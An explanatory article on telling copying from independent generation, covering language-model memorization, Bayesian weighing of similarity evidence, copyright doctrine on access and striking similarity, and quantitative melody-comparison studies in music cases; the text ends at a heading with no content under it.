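# Telling copying from independent generation in AI model outputs

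## What counts as evidence of copying

When two texts, tunes or computer programs match, one may be a copy of the other, or the match may have arisen without copying. Courts have had to decide which happened for as long as copyright has existed. Literary scholars, university examiners and people who study language models face the same task. Developers build language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from enormous collections of text, and the models sometimes output passages, code or exam answers that already exist elsewhere. Whether such an output came from the training text can affect the outcome of copyright suits over large sums of money. It also determines whether a model's high test score reflects ability or earlier exposure to the answers.

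### Explanations of a match

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a short story, and the story opens, "The keeper lit the lamp at four, and by five the whole bay had vanished into fog." A reader then finds the same seventeen words in a story published in 1962.

If a human writer had produced the sentence, we would first suspect deliberate copying, with the older story in front of them. The nearest equivalent for a chatbot is a user who pastes the 1962 story into the prompt and asks for something like it. A human writer might also have read the story years ago, forgotten it, and mistaken the remembered sentence for a new one. A model can likewise reproduce a passage from its training data when nobody asked for it.

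Deliberate and unintentional copying are both derivation, meaning that the later text resembles the earlier one because it came from it. American courts have long agreed that copying need not be intentional. *Proving Copying* (Balganesh and Menell, 2022), a study of how courts infer copying, cites a 1938 film case in which the judges counted both deliberate and unintentional use as piracy.

The match could instead come from a common source. The 1962 writer may have taken the sentence from a lighthouse keeper's published logbook that is also in the chatbot's training data. A shared convention could also produce a match, since stories about lighthouses tend to contain lamps and fog. Or the same words could appear in the same order by chance, with no link between the two texts. In all three cases, the chatbot generated its sentence independently of the 1962 story.

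How plausibly chance explains a resemblance depends on how many works exist and in how many ways they can differ. Suchow and Gürkan (2023) worked this out for computer-generated portraits in *Coincidental Generation*. They define coincidental generation as a model creating a new item that people could confuse with an existing one, when the existing item is absent from the training data and nobody intended the likeness. They treat faces as points in a space where distance stands for perceived difference. With N points in D dimensions, the average distance between a point and its nearest neighbour shrinks roughly as (1/N)^(1/D). If N grows a millionfold, that distance falls by about three quarters in ten dimensions but by little more than one percent in a thousand.

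Suchow and Gürkan put the number of dimensions of perceived faces at between 7 and 12 and the number of people who will ever live at about 200 billion. They conclude that every synthetic portrait resembles some real person, past, present or future. This relies on the simplifying assumption that faces are spread evenly through the space, but in words and music too, chance resemblance is more likely when there are fewer ways to vary. A full page can vary in far more ways than a short phrase, so a matching page is much harder to attribute to chance.

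This definition leaves out a case that matters a good deal for language models, where the matching text was in the training data but the model would have produced it anyway. For example, any competent model will write that Paris is the capital of France. Thousands of its training documents contain that sentence, and removing any one of them would not change the model's output.

### How training leaves a passage in a model

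A language model processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, an algorithm goes through the collected text and repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

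*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the stages around this process. Developers compile digitized works into datasets and train a "base" model on them. They or others may then fine-tune the model (train it further for some purpose) and embed it in a service with a convenient interface. They also adjust it based on ratings of its outputs. A passage can therefore enter at more than one stage, and the finished service may behave differently from its base model.

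The model does not contain a file of the 1962 story. Most of the effect of training is general, spread over spelling, grammar, facts and style. But sometimes training on a particular sequence gives that sequence an unusually high probability, which researchers call memorization. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the effect can be large. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of one half, which is already good guessing, it has about one chance in a quadrillion of producing the whole passage. At 99 percent per token, the chance is about 60 percent. Getting a model to output a memorized sequence is called extraction.

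A model can assign a passage high probability without having memorized it. For example, it will count correctly from one to fifty whichever documents its developers left out of the training data. A passage's probability is unusually high only if it is higher than it would be had the model never trained on that passage, so experimenters compare suspected passages with matched controls, which are similar texts from outside the training data.

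### Weighing a match

A similarity is evidence of copying if it is more probable with copying than without it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed similarity if there was copying, divided by its probability if there was none. The higher the ratio, the stronger the evidence for copying, and a ratio of 1 means the similarity is not evidence for or against it.

Many methods in this field reduce similarity to a yes-or-no test that flags likely copies. The test's power is the chance that it flags a real copy, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-copies it flags. Calculating the probability that a flagged item is a copy also requires the base rate, which is the share of copies among all items tested.

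Suppose that 1 in 100 of a chatbot's outputs is a copy, and that a test for copying has a power of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 5 percent. Among 10,000 outputs, the test flags 90 of the 100 copies and 495 of the 9,900 outputs that are not copies. Copies therefore make up 90 of the 585 flagged outputs, or about 15 percent.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, gives the same answer more briefly. The odds of copying after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Here the odds start at 1 to 99 and the likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 5, or 18, so the odds become 18 to 99.

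In this example, lowering the false-positive rate helps much more than raising the power. Raising the power to 100 percent would increase the share of real copies among flagged outputs only to about 17 percent, while cutting the false-positive rate to one in a thousand would increase it to 90 percent. The share also depends on how common copying is. If half of all outputs were copies, about 95 percent of the outputs flagged by the original test would be real copies. A test that works quite well on a short list of suspected outputs can therefore be nearly useless for screening all of a chatbot's traffic.

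People easily confuse the probability of the evidence given copying with the probability of copying given the evidence. Even Balganesh and Menell, who explain likelihood ratios to lawyers with some care, write the ratio correctly in symbols but describe it the wrong way round in words. In the example, someone who made this mistake would take a 5 percent false-positive rate to mean a 95 percent chance of copying, when the actual chance is 15 percent.

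### How courts prove copying

Copyright law has an unusually well-developed practice for distinguishing copying from independent creation, because independent creation is a complete defence. An author who writes a story that matches another author's word for word, without having drawn on it, does not infringe. The claimant must therefore first prove that the defendant in fact copied. The court asks only after that whether the defendant took too much, which American judges call improper or unlawful appropriation.

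For factual copying, the works need "probative" similarities, meaning ones that point to copying. These can be small, and they may be in material that nobody can own, such as a shared misprint or a common chord sequence. Unlawful appropriation requires "substantial" similarity in protected expression, so a defendant who admits to copying can still win if they took only ideas. Factual copying is the question that has a counterpart in the study of models, regardless of how a court might rule on liability.

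Direct proof of copying, such as an admission or an eyewitness, is rare. Claimants usually rely on access, meaning the defendant's opportunity to encounter the earlier work, together with probative similarity. Balganesh and Menell fit this into an older scheme for circumstantial evidence, in which access is a precondition for copying and similarity is a result of it. The act itself may also leave traces. Evidence of this kind was once very rare, but courts now accept the IP address of a computer used to download a film.

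In *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, considered what counts as access to a work posted online. A photographer claimed that the musician Lil Nas X had imitated twelve of his Instagram photographs, which had drawn between 8 and 75 "likes" each. A claimant can establish access by showing that the work was widely disseminated, or that a chain of events linking the work to the defendant makes it reasonably possible, not just barely possible, that the defendant saw it. The court held that the photographs' availability on a platform that both men used, and that had over a billion users, was not enough to show access. It also rejected the argument that Instagram's algorithm would have recommended the photographs, because the complaint did not plausibly allege that the musician had followed or liked anything connected with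 them.

The photographer also argued that so many resemblances pointed to copying, but the Ninth Circuit answered that several similar works do not prove access. Statistically, twelve unrelated coincidences would be far more surprising than one and would raise the odds of copying more. These resemblances were related, however, because both men posed in the same genre and drew on its conventions. The judges also thought the similarities were limited.

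A claimant with no evidence of access can prove copying only by showing "striking" similarity. In *Arnstein v. Porter* (1946), the leading case on the test for infringement, the federal appeals court in New York required similarities so striking that they rule out independent creation. Judge Richard Posner later explained that this can suffice because a similarity too close to be an accident is itself evidence that the defendant had access. Courts differ on how far to trust this inference. In *Selle v. Gibb*, a case about a melody, the judges also wanted other evidence of access.

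Chiba-Okabe (2024), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Copyright Disputes and Generative AI Safety*, turned these rules into a small mathematical model. Let C = 1 stand for factual copying and A = 1 for access. S is the level of probative similarity, and EA is the strength of the evidence of access apart from similarity. The model then has these parts:

- P(C=1 | A=0) = 0. Nobody can copy a work without access to it.
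- P(C=1 | A=1, S=i) = αᵢ. This is the probability of copying, given access and similarity at level i. It does not fall as similarity rises.
- P(A=1 | S=i, EA=j) = βᵢⱼ. This is the probability of access, given the similarity and the other evidence. It does not fall as either grows stronger.
- Once it is settled whether there was access, EA carries no further information about copying or similarity.

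Since copying without access has probability zero, only the cases with access contribute, and the probability of copying is a product:

P(C=1 | S=i, EA=j) = αᵢ × βᵢⱼ

The claimant proves copying if its probability exceeds a threshold λ. Civil courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which most people read as λ = 0.5. In a striking similarity case, the likeness is the only evidence of access. If ρ is the probability of copying given access and a striking likeness, and σ is the probability of access given that likeness alone, the claimant needs ρσ > λ. With ρ at 0.95 and σ at 0.9, for instance, the product is about 0.86, which is above 0.5.

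### The inverse ratio rule

For decades some American courts also applied the inverse ratio rule, under which stronger proof of access lowers the amount of similarity a claimant must show, and vice versa. Balganesh and Menell trace the rule's first full statement to a 1950 California decision. The Ninth Circuit adopted it in 1977, in a suit against McDonald's, but conceded that nobody could quantify it.

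The Ninth Circuit abandoned the inverse ratio rule in *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over whether the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" came from an earlier song called "Taurus". The jury had found that two members of the band had access to "Taurus", which was on an album the guitarist Jimmy Page owned, but that the original elements of the two compositions were not sufficiently similar. On appeal, the claimant objected that the trial judge had not told the jury about the rule.

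The judges in *Skidmore* rejected the inverse ratio rule, under which stronger proof of access lowers the similarity needed to show copying. The rule is not in the copyright statute, and by their count most of the appeals courts that had considered it had rejected it. Their own court's earlier panels had applied it confusingly, sometimes to factual copying and sometimes to unlawful appropriation. Taken to its logical extreme, the rule would let complete proof of access replace any showing of similarity. The judges also said that it favoured popular works, because access to them is easier to prove, and that access means less and less when so much is available on demand. Access can still serve as circumstantial evidence of copying. The US Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the law firm Cowan, Liebowitz & Latman.

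Chiba-Okabe proved that for factual copying the rule follows from the product formula. Suppose some level of similarity is just enough to pass λ when the evidence of access is weak. Stronger evidence of access cannot make βᵢⱼ smaller, so the same level of similarity still passes, and a lower one may. As an invented example, let λ be 0.5, let α be 0.3 for slight similarity, 0.6 for moderate and 0.9 for close, and let β depend only on the evidence of access. If weak evidence gives β = 0.6, only close similarity passes (0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54). If strong evidence gives β = 0.95, moderate similarity is enough (0.6 × 0.95 = 0.57).

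With these numbers, access also cannot replace similarity. When similarity is slight, the product never exceeds 0.3, however certain the access, because αᵢ caps it. The complaint about popular works is somewhat weaker too, because a song that everybody has heard is more likely to have been copied than one that nobody has, and a rule of evidence that ignored this would be less accurate.

A group of law professors argued in *Skidmore* that once access is plausible, more proof of it should count for nothing. Their argument holds only once access is certain, because β is then 1 and cannot go higher. In Chiba-Okabe's model, access either happened or it did not, so once a songwriter is proven to have played a record, proof that she owned five copies adds nothing. Balganesh and Menell want repeated exposure to count. They write that fifty hearings make copying more probable than one, which is plausible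 for human memory, although they also say in a footnote that having access does not make copying more likely. The disagreement is over whether exposure itself is a matter of degree, and *Skidmore* does not separate that question from the strength of the proof.

No one in this exchange disputes that courts were wrong to let proof of access reduce the *substantial* similarity needed for unlawful appropriation. But Balganesh and Menell say that the Ninth Circuit had already corrected this mistake in 2018, and that the judges in *Skidmore* misread the other courts, some of which still use the rule for factual copying. They prefer the English High Court's approach in *Sheeran v. Chokri* (2022), where the judge weighed access and similarity together. He reasoned that limited proof of access might be enough for an intricate work, but not for a simple one made of common elements. He found the evidence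 of access speculative and ruled for the singer Ed Sheeran, so a sliding scale need not favour the party alleging copying.

American practice remains somewhat inconsistent. *Woodland* left open whether strong similarity can still make up for weak access. Yet courts still recognize striking similarity, which is the extreme case of that idea. Justia's *U.S. 9th Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries* describe a case that failed because the claimant, Biani, had plausibly alleged neither access nor striking similarity.

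The Bayesian reading has limits. Nobody in a courtroom knows the values of αᵢ or βᵢⱼ, and Chiba-Okabe acknowledges sustained criticism of probabilistic accounts of legal fact-finding. The assumption that evidence of access bears on copying only through access can also fail. For example, if a witness saw the defendant transcribing the older song, that testimony is evidence of the copying itself as well as of access. Still, the formula is useful even without numbers because it shows which quantity each piece of evidence affects.

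### When access is almost certain

For a language model, access means that the work was in the training data or the prompt. Chiba-Okabe notes that legal writers often treat presence in the training data as enough to prove access. The user's access is a separate matter, since a user who knows the older story can steer the chatbot towards it.

Developers collect text in bulk, including obscure pages as well as popular ones. A program that gathers public images by the million might well have collected the Instagram photographs in *Woodland*, which a person would probably never have come across. A claimant who could show that a program had collected their work would meet the access requirement, which the photographer did not.

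Evidence that is nearly always present, whether or not copying occurred, does little to distinguish copying from its alternatives. Copying requires access, so the likelihood ratio for proven access is 1 divided by the probability of access without copying. If a songwriter who did not copy had a 1 in 20 chance of hearing an obscure song, proof that she heard it multiplies the odds of copying by 20. If a model's training data include 95 percent of all texts of the relevant kind, proof that they include a given text multiplies the odds by about 1.05.

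In the product formula, β is then close to 1, so the probability of copying is about αᵢ. Striking similarity also loses its special role, because there is little left to infer about access. If a developer keeps the training data secret, though, access may still be in doubt, and a close match can be useful evidence of access. That leaves the probability of copying given access and a certain degree of similarity, which Bayes's rule splits into the base rate of copying among outputs of that kind and the likelihood ratio of the match.

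Judges draw on their experience of how people write and compose to estimate how likely a similarity is to arise without copying. They have no comparable experience of a program that has trained on much of what people have published and can produce fluent, conventional prose on any subject. For the sentence about the lighthouse, one would need to know how often a model trained without the 1962 story would write the same seventeen words in answer to the same request. A laboratory can test this by training a second model without the story, which is impossible with a human author, although it is very expensive for a large model.

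## Melody comparison in music copyright cases

In music disputes, courts turn to forensic musicologists to help judge how likely a resemblance would be without copying. These experts compare songs note by note and testify about what the songs share and how unusual those similarities are. A melody is a short sequence drawn from a small set of notes, so matches are easy to count but also more likely to occur by accident than in prose.

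Musicologize's *Music Expert Witness Services* describes a music expert witness's role as explaining only the musical facts and leaving the decision about infringement to the court. The court enforced that limit in a case over Dua Lipa's "Levitating", excluding the experts' statements that the similarities established infringement, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *Larball Publishing Company, Inc. v. Dua Lipa* (2025).

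### Steps in a comparison

The expert usually begins by transcribing both recordings, preferably without relying on anyone else's transcription, because a transcriber who expects a match can easily hear an unclear note as the matching one.

The expert then transposes both melodies into the same key. Listeners recognize a tune by the distances between its notes, so "Three Blind Mice" is the same tune whether it starts E–D–C or F♯–E–D. Next, the expert aligns the melodies by writing one above the other so that corresponding notes line up, leaving a gap wherever one melody has a note that the other lacks.

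A shared pitch may mean little if the rhythm or harmony differs. In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* (2023), forensic musicologist Brian McBrearty gives an example from the "Blurred Lines" case. One of the two disputed phrases sits on the home chord, where the music is at rest, and the other on the chord that pulls most strongly back towards it. McBrearty therefore considers the shared notes less alike.

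After aligning the melodies, the expert discounts material that many songs share. Thousands of blues songs use the same scale and the same twelve-bar chord sequence, so finding these in two blues songs is hardly evidence of copying.

Finally, the expert searches for earlier works with the same feature. These last two steps largely decided the "Levitating" case, which Dua Lipa won without a trial. The claimants said the song had taken its "signature melody" from older songs, including "Don Diablo". According to MusicRadar's *A musical style defined by plaintiffs as pop with a disco feel*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla found only groups of repeated notes descending a scale, plus one extra note. She pointed out that composers from Mozart to the Bee Gees had used similar figures.

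An earlier work by the defendant is especially useful evidence. Müllensiefen and Cason, in *Singing from the same sheet*, cite an English case about the theme from *Chariots of Fire*. The court called the disputed figure a musical commonplace and observed that the theme's composer had used it before the claimant's piece existed. An earlier work by a third party is weaker evidence, because even if someone else arrived at the feature first, the defendant may still have taken it from the claimant.

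### Harrison and the Bee Gees

"He's So Fine", by the Chiffons, reached number one in the United States in 1963. George Harrison released "My Sweet Lord" as a single in 1971, and the publisher of the older song sued. In *Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs* (1976), the judge concluded that the two were the same song with different words, but he did not find that Harrison had copied deliberately. According to *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases* (Yuan, Cronin and colleagues, 2023), the judge reasoned that Harrison's subconscious knew the tune had already worked in a song that Harrison did not consciously remember.

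If copying can be unconscious, a composer's honest denial does little to rule it out. The court must then rely on evidence of access and similarity, and a song's reaching number one is strong evidence of access. Nobody could check the judge's conclusion, though, because a songwriter who had half-remembered the Chiffons and one who had found the same notes by himself could give the same account of writing the song.

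In *Selle v. Gibb* (1983), the melodies were also close, but the evidence of access was far weaker. Ronald Selle, who wrote "Let It End" in 1975 but never published it, sued the Bee Gees over their 1977 song "How Deep Is Your Love". Yuan and colleagues write that the band escaped liability by establishing that they were extremely unlikely to have known Selle's song. In the product formula from the previous section, the probability of copying given access and similarity may have been high, but the probability of access was close to zero.

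### What may be compared

A central question in *Williams v. Gaye* (2018) was whether the jury should hear Marvin Gaye's recording of "Got to Give It Up" or only a rendition of the sheet music. Gaye's copyright rested on sheet music deposited with the US Copyright Office, but much of what listeners found similar in "Blurred Lines", the 2013 hit by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, was in the recordings: the beat, the instruments and the general feel. The jury found that "Blurred Lines" infringed Gaye's song and awarded more than $5 million.

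The appeals court upheld the verdict, with one of the three judges dissenting. She thought the Gaye family's expert had picked out brief snippets and presented a "constellation" of elements that nobody can own as if it were a substantial similarity. The majority held that the verdict was not open to review after a full trial, and did not endorse the jury's musical judgment.

A later judge took a stricter view of what was protected when Ed Sheeran faced a claim over another song recorded by Gaye, "Let's Get It On". Frankfurt Kurnit's *Was Ed Sheeran Thinking About Get It On* quotes the judge's reasoning that the drums, bass, horns and vocal performance were not in the deposited sheet music and so had no protection. The jurors heard a computer-generated rendition of the sheet music and found for Sheeran.

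This makes sense for deciding whether a defendant took too much protected expression. It also discards evidence, such as a borrowed bass line, that could help show whether the defendant copied at all. However, courts have a good reason to worry about how jurors use the recordings. Yuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Jamie Lund, published in 2011, that used pairs of melodies from real cases. When Lund altered features such as tempo, key and orchestration but left the melodies unchanged, ordinary listeners reached different judgments about infringement for the same pair. She concluded that the "lay listener test", which relies on a jury's overall impression, was flawed. Her experiment covered only two cases and did not include the original recordings.

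### A combination of common elements

A hook can combine common elements in an unusual way. The Ninth Circuit relied on this in 2025 when it revived a claim against Sam Smith and Normani over their 2019 hit "Dancing With a Stranger". The claimant, Sound and Color, owns a 2015 song with almost the same title. A lower court had ruled for the singers without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Sound and Color, LLC v. Samuel Smith* (2025) explains that the appeals judges thought the older hook might be protectable as a unique selection and arrangement of unprotectable elements. The judges wrote that a jury could find the hooks shared "the same combination of unprotectable elements in substantial amounts", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Copyright suit against Sam Smith, Normani revived by 9th Circuit* (2025).

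The claimant's argument in the *Sound and Color v Sam Smith joint brief* (2026) is sound only if the shared elements are independent of each other. Suppose two hooks share four features, each of which occurs in one hook in five. If the features are independent, all four will coincide by chance about once in 625 comparisons. But the claimant lists the sequence of pitches, the melodic contour, and the rhythm and placement of the lyrics. The pitches determine the contour, which is the pattern of rises and falls. And two songwriters who set nearly the same title phrase will tend to place its stressed syllables on strong beats. Counting such features separately makes a coincidence look rarer than it is.

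The singers' defence also relied on a weak argument about chance. The claimant brought up Smith's earlier settlement of a claim over a Tom Petty song. Asked at a deposition how Petty's song had ended up in Smith's, Smith answered that there were "only so many notes on a piano", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sam Smith and Normani move to end Dancing With a Stranger copyright*. Ronald Sadoff, one of the defendants' own experts, rejected this reasoning. The number of notes matters much less than the number of sequences that songwriters are likely to make from them. The defendants called the Petty comparison outlandish and said that an old settlement is not evidence of copying.

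Experts often disagree about what is common. In a 2026 dispute over rhythm patterns, the court refused to rule for either side before trial because their experts gave credible but conflicting accounts, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Browne v. Donalds* (2026). Such disagreements have led researchers to look for measurements that do not depend on who hired the expert.

### Percent Melodic Identity

The simplest of these measurements is Percent Melodic Identity, or PMI. Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, adapted it from software that biologists use to compare DNA and protein sequences. The user transposes both melodies into C and gives every note the same length, which removes the rhythm. An algorithm then inserts gaps to find the best overall alignment, and counts the positions where the notes are identical. With ID as the number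 of identical notes, and L₁ and L₂ as the lengths of the two melodies,

PMI = 100 × ID / ((L₁ + L₂) / 2)

Suppose one melody has 12 notes, the other has 14, and 7 aligned notes are identical. The average length is 13 notes, so the PMI is 7 / 13, or 53.8 percent. If the transcriber had heard one of the seven matching notes differently, the PMI would be 6 / 13, or 46.2 percent.

A difference of this size can reverse the prediction, because researchers predict infringement when PMI is above a cutoff. Savage and colleagues used a cutoff of 50 percent, and two later studies, described below, used 46.8 and 44.6 percent. A pair of melodies at 53.8 percent is above all three cutoffs, while a pair at 46.2 percent is above only the lowest.

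PMI does not correct for matches that occur by chance. Yuan and colleagues measured a PMI of 45 percent between the "signature phrases" of "Got to Give It Up" and "Blurred Lines", and estimated that random melodies from the same scales would match at least that well about one time in five. McBrearty found this hard to believe, except on a very narrow definition of "same". PMI does use a narrow definition, which counts only pitch and order, and the algorithm can insert gaps, which helps it find matches even in unrelated tunes. Longer melodies would reach 45 percent by chance less often, but unrelated phrases as short as these will often exceed a cutoff of 44.6 percent.

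PMI also gives seven notes of a descending scale the same value as seven notes of a strange and memorable leap. Pendzich and Müllensiefen (2009) had already tried to fix this. They cut each melody into short motives, which are runs of one to four pitch intervals, and weighted each motive by its rarity in a database of 14,063 pop songs:

weight = log (songs in the database / songs containing the motive)

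In their example, "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", a repeated note followed by an upward leap of a fifth has a weight of 1.57. A repeated note followed by a step down, which is far more common, has a weight of 0.16. Their best measures then compare the weight of the motives that two songs share with the weight of those found in only one:

similarity = shared / (shared + α × claimant's only + β × defendant's only)

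Setting α to 1 and β to 0 gives the share of the claimant's weighted material that also appears in the defendant's song. Müllensiefen and Cason report that taking the claimant's perspective in this way gave the best results. This fits English law, under which courts consider how important the copied part is to the claimant's work. The weights put into numbers the musicologist's instruction to discount common material.

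### Agreement with the courts

Pendzich and Müllensiefen tested their measures on 20 American disputes about melody, 7 of which courts had ruled to be infringement. The best version matched 18 of the decisions. Savage and colleagues used percent melodic identity (PMI) on the same cases and matched 16. Courts had found no infringement in 11 of the 13 pairs that scored below 50 percent, and infringement in 5 of the 7 that scored above it.

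Yuan, Oishi and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual vs. Automated Judgements of Music Copyright Infringement*, corrected the transcriptions and assembled 17 cases, 14 American and 3 Japanese. Percent melodic identity (PMI) matched 12 of the 17 decisions. It exceeded the cutoff in 8 of the 9 cases where courts had found infringement, but also in 4 of the 8 where they had not. Compared with the 2018 test, two cases changed from wrong to right and three from right to wrong. The researchers attribute such changes partly to errors and uncertainty in transcription.

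In 2023, Yuan and colleagues expanded the set to 40 cases from seven jurisdictions, decided between 1915 and 2018. Many of these were about lyrics, rhythm or timbre as well as melody. At a cutoff of 44.6 percent, PMI matched 30 of the 40 decisions. It correctly predicted 14 of the 18 findings of infringement (a sensitivity of 0.78) and 16 of the 22 findings of no infringement (a specificity of 0.73).

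More elaborate methods have since scored higher. Yuan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Delfina Malandrino and others, in which some algorithms predicted 88 to 90 percent of decisions. In *Quantitative Analysis of Melodic Similarity in Music Copyright Infringement Cases* (2024), Park, Kim and colleagues borrowed techniques from language processing. They used more than 18,000 Dutch folk tunes to learn which runs of notes recur often enough to treat as "words". They then represented each word numerically, averaged the representations in each song with weights for salience and rarity, and compared the two songs' averages. They analysed 108 of the 116 cases they collected, leaving out settlements with no official payment or public record of royalties or credit. They also reported results for the two sets of cases that Yuan and colleagues used, minus one dispute that involved no melody.

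The table compares each result with the score from ignoring the music and always predicting the more common verdict.

| Study | Method | Decisions matched | Always predicting the more common verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendzich and Müllensiefen | Motives weighted by rarity | 18 of 20 (90%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Savage and colleagues | PMI | 16 of 20 (80%) | 13 of 20 (65%) |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2020 | PMI | 12 of 17 (71%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
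| Yuan and colleagues, 2023 | PMI | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Park and colleagues | Weighted melodic "words" | 16 of 17 (94%) | 9 of 17 (53%) |
| Park and colleagues | Weighted melodic "words" | 31 of 39 (79%) | 21 of 39 (54%) |

The two results from Park and colleagues are a reason not to trust small samples. Their method was right in 16 of the 17 cases, but its advantage over PMI nearly disappears in the larger set. They also tried many combinations of dictionary size, weighting and scaling, and the best combination differed between the two sets.

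### What listeners hear

What ordinary people hear matters in copyright law, so Yuan and colleagues also asked listeners. In the 2023 study, 28 people heard the disputed passages as full recordings. Another 23 heard the melodies played on a computer piano and read the lyrics as text. Participants read a version of the instructions that American juries receive, then rated each pair's similarity from 1 to 5 and said whether the second song infringed.

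On average, listeners agreed with the courts in 57.9 percent of cases with full recordings, 57.5 percent with melodies alone and 51.5 percent with lyrics alone. Always answering "no infringement" would have agreed with the courts 55 percent of the time, and the listeners did lean towards "no". Listeners with musical training did about as well as those without, although few had such training.

The listeners' similarity ratings were more informative than their verdicts. When the researchers averaged the ratings of the full recordings for each case and chose the best cutoff, agreement rose to 83 percent, higher than with PMI. The listeners ranked pairs by similarity fairly well but were poor at deciding how much similarity is too much. Melodies alone did not work best, although the researchers had expected them to because courts have traditionally emphasized melody. In Harrison's case, an extreme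 example, the notes of the two songs match closely, yet people who heard the full recordings rated their similarity below 2 out of 5.

In the 2020 study, 20 listeners also compared each defendant's song with a randomly chosen claimant's song from another case. They were right nearly 100 percent of the time. The correct answer was always "no", which listeners tended to give anyway, so this result is weak evidence of their ability to detect copying. But it shows that disputed pairs are much harder to judge than random ones.

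### Why these are not error rates for detecting copying

These studies measured how often PMI agreed with verdicts on infringement, which can depend on much besides melody, so the 25 percent error rate is not a rate of errors in detecting copying. The songs in *Selle v. Gibb* had a PMI of 63 percent, higher than the 58 percent for "He's So Fine" and "My Sweet Lord". The Bee Gees won because of the evidence about access, so a correct measurement of close similarity counts as a miss. Another miss is *Fantasy v. Fogerty*, in which the songwriter John Fogerty was accused of copying a song he had written himself. Savage and colleagues attribute all four of their misses to circumstances like these.

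Verdicts can also be wrong. McBrearty thinks the "Blurred Lines" verdict was, and would give credit to any algorithm that produced the opposite result. In Harrison's case, the judge inferred unconscious copying largely from the similarity of the tunes. A similarity algorithm that produces the same result repeats part of his reasoning, so the match is not independent evidence that either is right.

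The cases are also an unusual selection. Lawsuits are expensive, so people tend to settle strong claims and drop hopeless ones, leaving the courts with the ambiguous pairs. One exception among the 40 cases is a Japanese dispute between Harumaki Gohan and Mori, which ended without a court decision. The two melodies were 100 percent identical, and the publisher publicly admitted infringement and dismissed the songwriter. Most such settlements leave no record. An algorithm might therefore do better on ordinary pairs of songs than on litigated ones.

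Another kind of selection probably has the opposite effect. Yuan and colleagues left out disputes about whether the shared material was protectable, such as those where both songs resembled a work in the public domain. McBrearty objects that judging similarity always involves asking how ordinary the shared material is. The excluded disputes would be especially useful for distinguishing copying from a common source, because they are the ones a similarity score is most likely to misclassify.

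Finally, the researchers chose their cutoffs using the same verdicts they were trying to predict. With 17 cases and a freely chosen cutoff, some agreement is almost guaranteed. In 2020, Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that their automated results were "probably" overfit, meaning they had tailored the cutoff to accidents of the sample. They put the chance of matching 12 or more cases by luck at 26 percent. When they applied the older cutoffs of 50 and 46.8 percent to the 40 cases, the number of matches fell from 30 to 27 and 28. Even these figures are somewhat inflated, because the sets of cases overlap. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) criticizes tests against court decisions more generally, because they are necessarily small and it is hard to verify whether their results hold elsewhere.

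### Tests with known copies

To measure error rates, researchers need pairs of songs whose history they know, which they can get most easily by making them. In *SSIMuse*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) pasted one to eight bars of one piece into another, sometimes stretching or compressing the bars in time. Their method, which represents each piece as a grid of pitch against time and compares the grids, gave higher scores to pairs that shared more copied bars and could detect a single copied bar.

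The method did less well on real songs. For each of 18 songs that courts had found to infringe, it had to identify the source among 39 older songs. It ranked the right one first in 9 cases, while a random guess would be right one time in 39. In the other 9, a song from an unrelated lawsuit scored higher than the one the defendant had supposedly copied. None of the three rival methods did better on this set.

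Lu, Geist and colleagues (2025), in *MelodySim*, trained a neural network on 1,568 songs and altered versions of them, which had new instruments, speeds and accompaniments but nearly the same melody. In their test, the network was right about 97 percent of the time. It identified essentially all the altered versions but also flagged about 6 percent of the unrelated pairs. That error rate would be tolerable for checking one suspected song, but a music service comparing a new song with a million others could expect around 60,000 false alarms. The researchers did not test the network on real disputes, and they suspected that it responded to the texture of the music as well as the melody.

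Music generators add a new way to derive one piece of music from another. For *Towards AI-Generated Music Plagiarism Detection as a Version Identification Problem* (2026), Koutsikos, Prokopiou and colleagues extracted 20-second clips of the disputed passages in 70 real plagiarism allegations. They gave these clips to three AI music generators as a starting point, with text prompts unrelated to the original style, and mixed the original vocals back in. They then changed the pitch and speed of many clips. The final dataset had 350,654 pairs of clips. About a third were supposed copies, and the rest were non-copies, some of them chosen because they sounded similar.

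The researchers' best detector identified 86.5 percent of the human pairs and 56.5 percent of the AI versions. When they also changed the pitch or speed of the AI versions, its detection rate for those versions fell to 50 percent. The detector also flagged about 6 percent of the pairs that were not copies, a figure calculated from the overall results. A simpler method, which measured only the overall distance between two clips, found 30.6 percent of the human pairs and 15 percent of the AI versions.

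The human and AI pairs define "copy" differently. A human pair counts as a copy if somebody alleged plagiarism, so the 86.5 percent figure measures agreement with accusers. The AI versions certainly derive from the originals, but some may no longer resemble them much, apart from the vocals. A detector that misses such a pair has failed to detect derivation, even though a listener might find nothing to object to.

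Koutsikos and colleagues also found that a classifier could score well on their test without any information about the melody. They trained it on five yes-or-no facts about whether the clips contained usable vocals, and it scored higher on their main measure than their final detector did. This happened because the presence of vocals was correlated with how they had constructed each pair, so they removed these facts from the detector.

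## How often people match by chance

We can't tell from a similarity score whether a match is more than a coincidence unless we know how often people produce equally close matches without copying. For songs, people often estimate this by counting the possible melodies and concluding that there are far too many for two songwriters to pick the same one by accident.

### Counting possible melodies

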